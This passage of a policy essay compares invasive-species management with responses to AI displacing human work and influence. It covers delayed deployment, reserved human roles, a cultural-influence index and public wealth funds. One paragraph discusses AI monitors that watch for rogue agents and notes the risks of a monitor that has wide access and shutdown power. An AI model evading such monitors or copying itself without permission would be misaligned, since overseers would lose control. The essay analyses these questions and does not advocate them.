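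Slowing an invader can also change the outcome of competition. For *Initial success of native grasses is contingent on multiple interactions* (2014), Young, Zefferman and colleagues sowed four native perennial grasses and four exotic annual grasses at three sites in northern California. In some plots they sowed both groups together. In others they sowed the exotics two weeks after rain had started the natives growing. The natives covered 73 to 99% less ground when sown together with the exotics than when sown alone. The head start raised native cover by 60 to 90%, depending on the site.

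No rain fell for five weeks after the second sowing, so the natives grew for almost a month before the exotics germinated, a longer head start than the researchers had planned. The team watered half of the plots to imitate a normal year. Watering clearly reduced the natives' advantage at Davis, the site with the densest plant cover, but had less effect at Hopland. At McLaughlin, the coolest site, it may have increased the advantage. The results cover only the first growing season, although an earlier experiment in the region suggested that a small lead can grow over several years.

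The team also sowed some exotics late in plots without natives, which tested whether lateness alone was the problem. These exotics covered nearly as much ground as those sown on time, so sowing late harmed exotics only where natives had used the delay to grow.

Slower deployment of AI would have a similar limitation. If a government delays AI in accountancy for five years and nobody changes how accountants train or work, accountants will face the same competition five years later. People have a long head start in existing occupations, so the extra time would be most useful in new kinds of work and new institutions, such as bodies that audit AI. The mechanism is only partly the same, because an established grass shades out seedlings, whereas an established accountant cannot stop her employer from buying software unless a law or contract allows her to.

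Even without preparation, delay allows retirements to replace some dismissals. Suppose AI halves the number of claims handlers an insurer needs, and their ages are spread evenly over a 40-year career. If the change takes 20 years, retirements alone can achieve this reduction. If it takes five, retirements remove only an eighth of the workforce, and the insurer has to dismiss another three-eighths. In both cases, young people lose the chance to enter the occupation.

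A fall in recruitment could prompt a slowdown in AI adoption while most workers still had jobs and votes. Competition is the main obstacle. A firm that waits may lose customers to one that does not, so a rule requiring the slowdown has to bind both. A country can impose such a rule fairly easily on pharmacies or courts, because people rarely go abroad to use them. It would struggle to impose one on software companies, and struggle even more with armies, unless its rivals slowed down too and each country could check that the others had.

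### Biological control

Biological control brings in an invader's natural enemy, usually an insect from the invader's native region. In 1888, the cottony cushion scale, a sap-sucking insect, was killing citrus trees in California. An Australian ladybird, the vedalia beetle, brought the scale under control.

Reported success rates differ partly because a programme can try several natural enemies. Roy and colleagues count successes in more than 60% of 347 programmes, but *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* reports that 74% of natural enemies released against insects and related pests failed, as did 62% of those released against weeds. If a programme tries three enemies, each with an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

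Natural enemies released for biological control seem to rarely harm species other than their targets. *Predicting natural enemy efficacy in biological control using ex-ante analyses* counts ten bad outcomes from more than 2,000 species of natural enemy. For weed control, *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found no known harm to other species from 91.6% of the enemies released, and fairly serious harm from only four introductions, all made decades ago. But these counts don't measure how severe each bad outcome was, and the rosy wolfsnail alone probably wiped out more than a hundred species of snail.

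The most notorious failure is the cane toad, which Australian officials released in Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles damaging sugar cane. It did little to control them, but it multiplied, spread across northern Australia and poisoned native predators that tried to eat it. The toad and the wolfsnail eat many kinds of prey, while the successful insects mostly depend on one or a few species. A specialist starves when its prey becomes rare, so it can do little damage elsewhere.

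The closest AI equivalent to biological control is the proposal to have trusted AI systems watch for dangerous ones, as Boudry expects tame AI to do. Competing firms would have reason to adopt it, since each wants protection from other people's rogue agents. But specialist insects are fairly safe because they starve when their prey runs out, whereas an AI monitor keeps running as long as its owner pays for the electricity. If the owner also gives it wide access to computers and the power to shut things down, it could be dangerous if it failed. People would have to test it while they could still detect its mistakes without its help.

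Helping native enemies recover, as pine martens did in the Irish midlands, is less risky than releasing new ones. The equivalent for AI is to strengthen existing checks on companies, such as courts, competition authorities and trade unions.

### Reserves

A reserve keeps a competitor or a developer out of part of a species' range, but it can be too small to sustain the species there. In *Time‐lagged effects of habitat fragmentation on terrestrial mammals in Madagascar*, Broekman, Hilbers and colleagues (2022) mapped the remaining habitat of 157 mammals, most of them lemurs, and simulated a century of random good and bad years in every patch to see which populations would die out. For 22% of the species, at least a tenth of the habitat was in patches too small to keep a population for 100 years.

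That share fell to 2% when the simulated animals could move between nearby patches. But movement did not help Grandidier's vontsira, a small carnivore, because even groups of neighbouring patches were too small for it. Broekman and colleagues lacked field data, so they estimated growth rates and population densities from body size. Under more pessimistic but plausible values, the 22% rose to 69%, so the comparison between isolated and connected patches is more reliable than either percentage.

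For people, a reserve would be a set of roles or decisions that the law closes to AI. It would work in much the same way as an ecological reserve, and a reserved role can also be too isolated to last. Suppose a country reserves 1,000 judgeships, each held for 20 years. It needs 50 new judges a year, and traditionally appoints lawyers with long experience. If AI does all the work of junior lawyers, the country will eventually have nobody qualified to appoint. The reserve would have to include some junior legal work or admit people from related occupations.

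Reserving a role for a person protects human influence only if that person makes the decision. The planted errors described earlier could reveal whether judges merely sign what the software drafts. If they do, lawmakers could require judges to decide before seeing the software's recommendation. Lawmakers would have to pass such a rule while they still made decisions without relying on AI.

Roles reserved for people can survive competition when the country that reserves them bears the drawbacks itself, such as slower courts. They would be hardest to keep in wartime, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. This is worrying because commanding soldiers is one of the strongest forms of influence people have.

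### Protecting human culture

Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, argues that culture needs protection most because people judge a cultural change by values that the change may already have altered. Somebody who has lost a job knows it, but somebody whose tastes AI has reshaped may simply like the result. Sahoo proposes an index of human cultural influence:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

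- Production is the share of widely consumed works that people created.
- Selection is the share of decisions about what audiences see that people make.
- Participation measures how much cultural interaction takes place between people instead of with AI.
- Diversity compares the range of languages, styles and values in AI's output with the range in human culture.
- The weights w₁ to w₄ add up to 1. Citizens' assemblies would help to set them.

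If any of the four measures fell by more than a set number of percentage points within 12 months, regulators would have to review the AI systems involved, and the companies would bear the burden of proof. This trigger is poorly suited to a gradual loss. With a limit of five points, a measure could fall four points a year, from 80% to 40% in a decade, without triggering a review. Sahoo also proposes warning levels, which would catch this decline if set high enough.

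The assemblies would consist of citizens chosen by lot, with guaranteed places for minorities, and regulators would have to follow the assemblies' decisions. New kinds of cultural AI would need permission before release. AI companies would also have to share licensing revenue with human creators, which would protect some income as well as influence.

The proposal combines screening with reserves, and both make sense here. But if AI can change people's values without their noticing, it can change assembly members' values too. Requiring advance permission helps only with products that have not yet influenced anyone. The index can also count human labour as human influence. A songwriter who copies whatever a recommendation algorithm promotes would raise the production score, even though the algorithm shaped the song.

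Sahoo acknowledges that strict countries would be at a disadvantage, since AI-generated films and music cross borders easily. Sahoo proposes an international body through which countries recognise each other's standards, so that a company meeting them gains access to a larger market. This could work if enough large markets joined. Requiring permission for cultural products could also threaten freedom of expression, because the authority could refuse permission to its critics.

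### Restoring habitat before a debt falls due

An extinction debt leaves time for repair, because a doomed species can recover if people restore its habitat before it dies out. The model plant from the discussion of extinction debt shows how the delay affects recovery. It occupied 20% of an intact habitat and was doomed after people destroyed a quarter of the sites. If they restore the whole habitat, the time it takes to grow from a share p₀ to a larger share p is

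t = 1/(c − m) × ln[p(p* − p₀) / (p₀(p* − p))]

where c is 0.025, m is 0.02 and p* is the original 20%. If people restore the habitat after 146 years, when the plant has fallen to 10%, it needs about 220 years to return to 15%. If they wait 1,255 years, until it has fallen to 1%, it needs about 810.

The model sets no deadline for restoration, but a real population has one, because chance can kill the last few plants and an Allee effect can prevent recovery even in a fully restored habitat. Full restoration may not be necessary, since simulations by Broekman and colleagues suggest that connecting patches could save many populations. The simulations did not test an actual restoration, though, and a corridor helps only if animals use it. Some repairs can work much faster than the plant model implies. Roy and colleagues report that restoring marshes invaded by a reed, *Phragmites australis*,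 can reverse the reed's long-term effects on marsh animals fairly quickly.

For people, the habitat is whatever gives them an income. Restoring it literally would mean bringing back paid work, which requires people who can still train new workers. Broad ownership and dividends support people without bringing back work, so they only partly match habitat restoration. A dividend that parliament votes on each year is like food in a bird feeder, which lasts only as long as somebody fills it. Shares that people own and can leave to their children are closer to restored habitat, provided the courts protect them.

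The necessary stake might be modest if the economy grew enough. Suppose AI triples output and wages disappear, and all income goes to owners of capital and land. A public fund receiving a fifth of that income would pay out 0.2 × 3 = 60% of today's output, as much as all workers earn now. If output only doubled, the fund would need 30% of income. The fund should own land as well as shares in AI companies, since rising rents could otherwise use up the dividend people receive.

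Timing is the main difficulty. A government can start a fund while voters still have influence, but once labour's share of income has clearly fallen, the owners of AI may be powerful enough to stop it. Waiting also makes the fund more expensive, because shares in successful companies will already have risen in price.

A public fund is less vulnerable to competition between states than a heavy tax on AI companies, because the companies might move elsewhere. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of foreign companies, so its income doesn't depend on where they operate. Countries without such savings would have to borrow, or persuade richer ones to share. A public fund would do little to preserve people's influence, since Kulveit and colleagues' warning about shifting the burden to the state applies fully to it.

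### Why removal is the wrong model for most AI

EPPO's *Evaluating the feasibility of eradication for terrestrial weed incursions* (2007) says that before trying to eradicate a plant, managers should check whether they can keep it from coming back, whether they have effective methods everywhere it grows, whether the benefits are greater than those of other approaches, and whether there is enough money to finish. They also need a suitable political setting, which rules out eradicating widely cultivated plants. The risk of failure rises with the number of agencies involved.

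By these standards, AI in general is a hopeless target for eradication. People all over the world use it for work, study and medical questions, and would resist losing it. Anyone with a copy of an openly available model could bring it back. Eradication would also require nearly every government to cooperate until it was complete.

The benefits of AI are also a reason not to ban it. Suppose an AI system adds $100 to a country's output and costs displaced workers $40. A ban would protect the workers but make the country $60 poorer. Taxing the gains to pay the workers $40 would leave them no worse off and preserve the country's $60 gain, minus the cost of collecting the tax. Slower deployment, broad ownership and reserved roles also let people keep at least some of the benefits.

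Removing something can itself do damage once people depend on it. Veitch and Clout warn that eliminating an introduced grazing animal can allow invasive plants to spread. A hospital that has relied on AI for 20 years might no longer employ enough people who can diagnose patients without it, and would have to train more before switching the system off.

The argument from benefits is strongest for income, because payments can replace lost income, but it holds for displaced workers only if somebody pays them. It is much weaker for influence, since a dividend does not restore a person's say over a court or a government, and it fails for survival, because nobody can compensate an extinct species. Removal is still the right model for AI that copies itself without permission, and refusing entry can be right for dangerous systems that nobody yet depends on.
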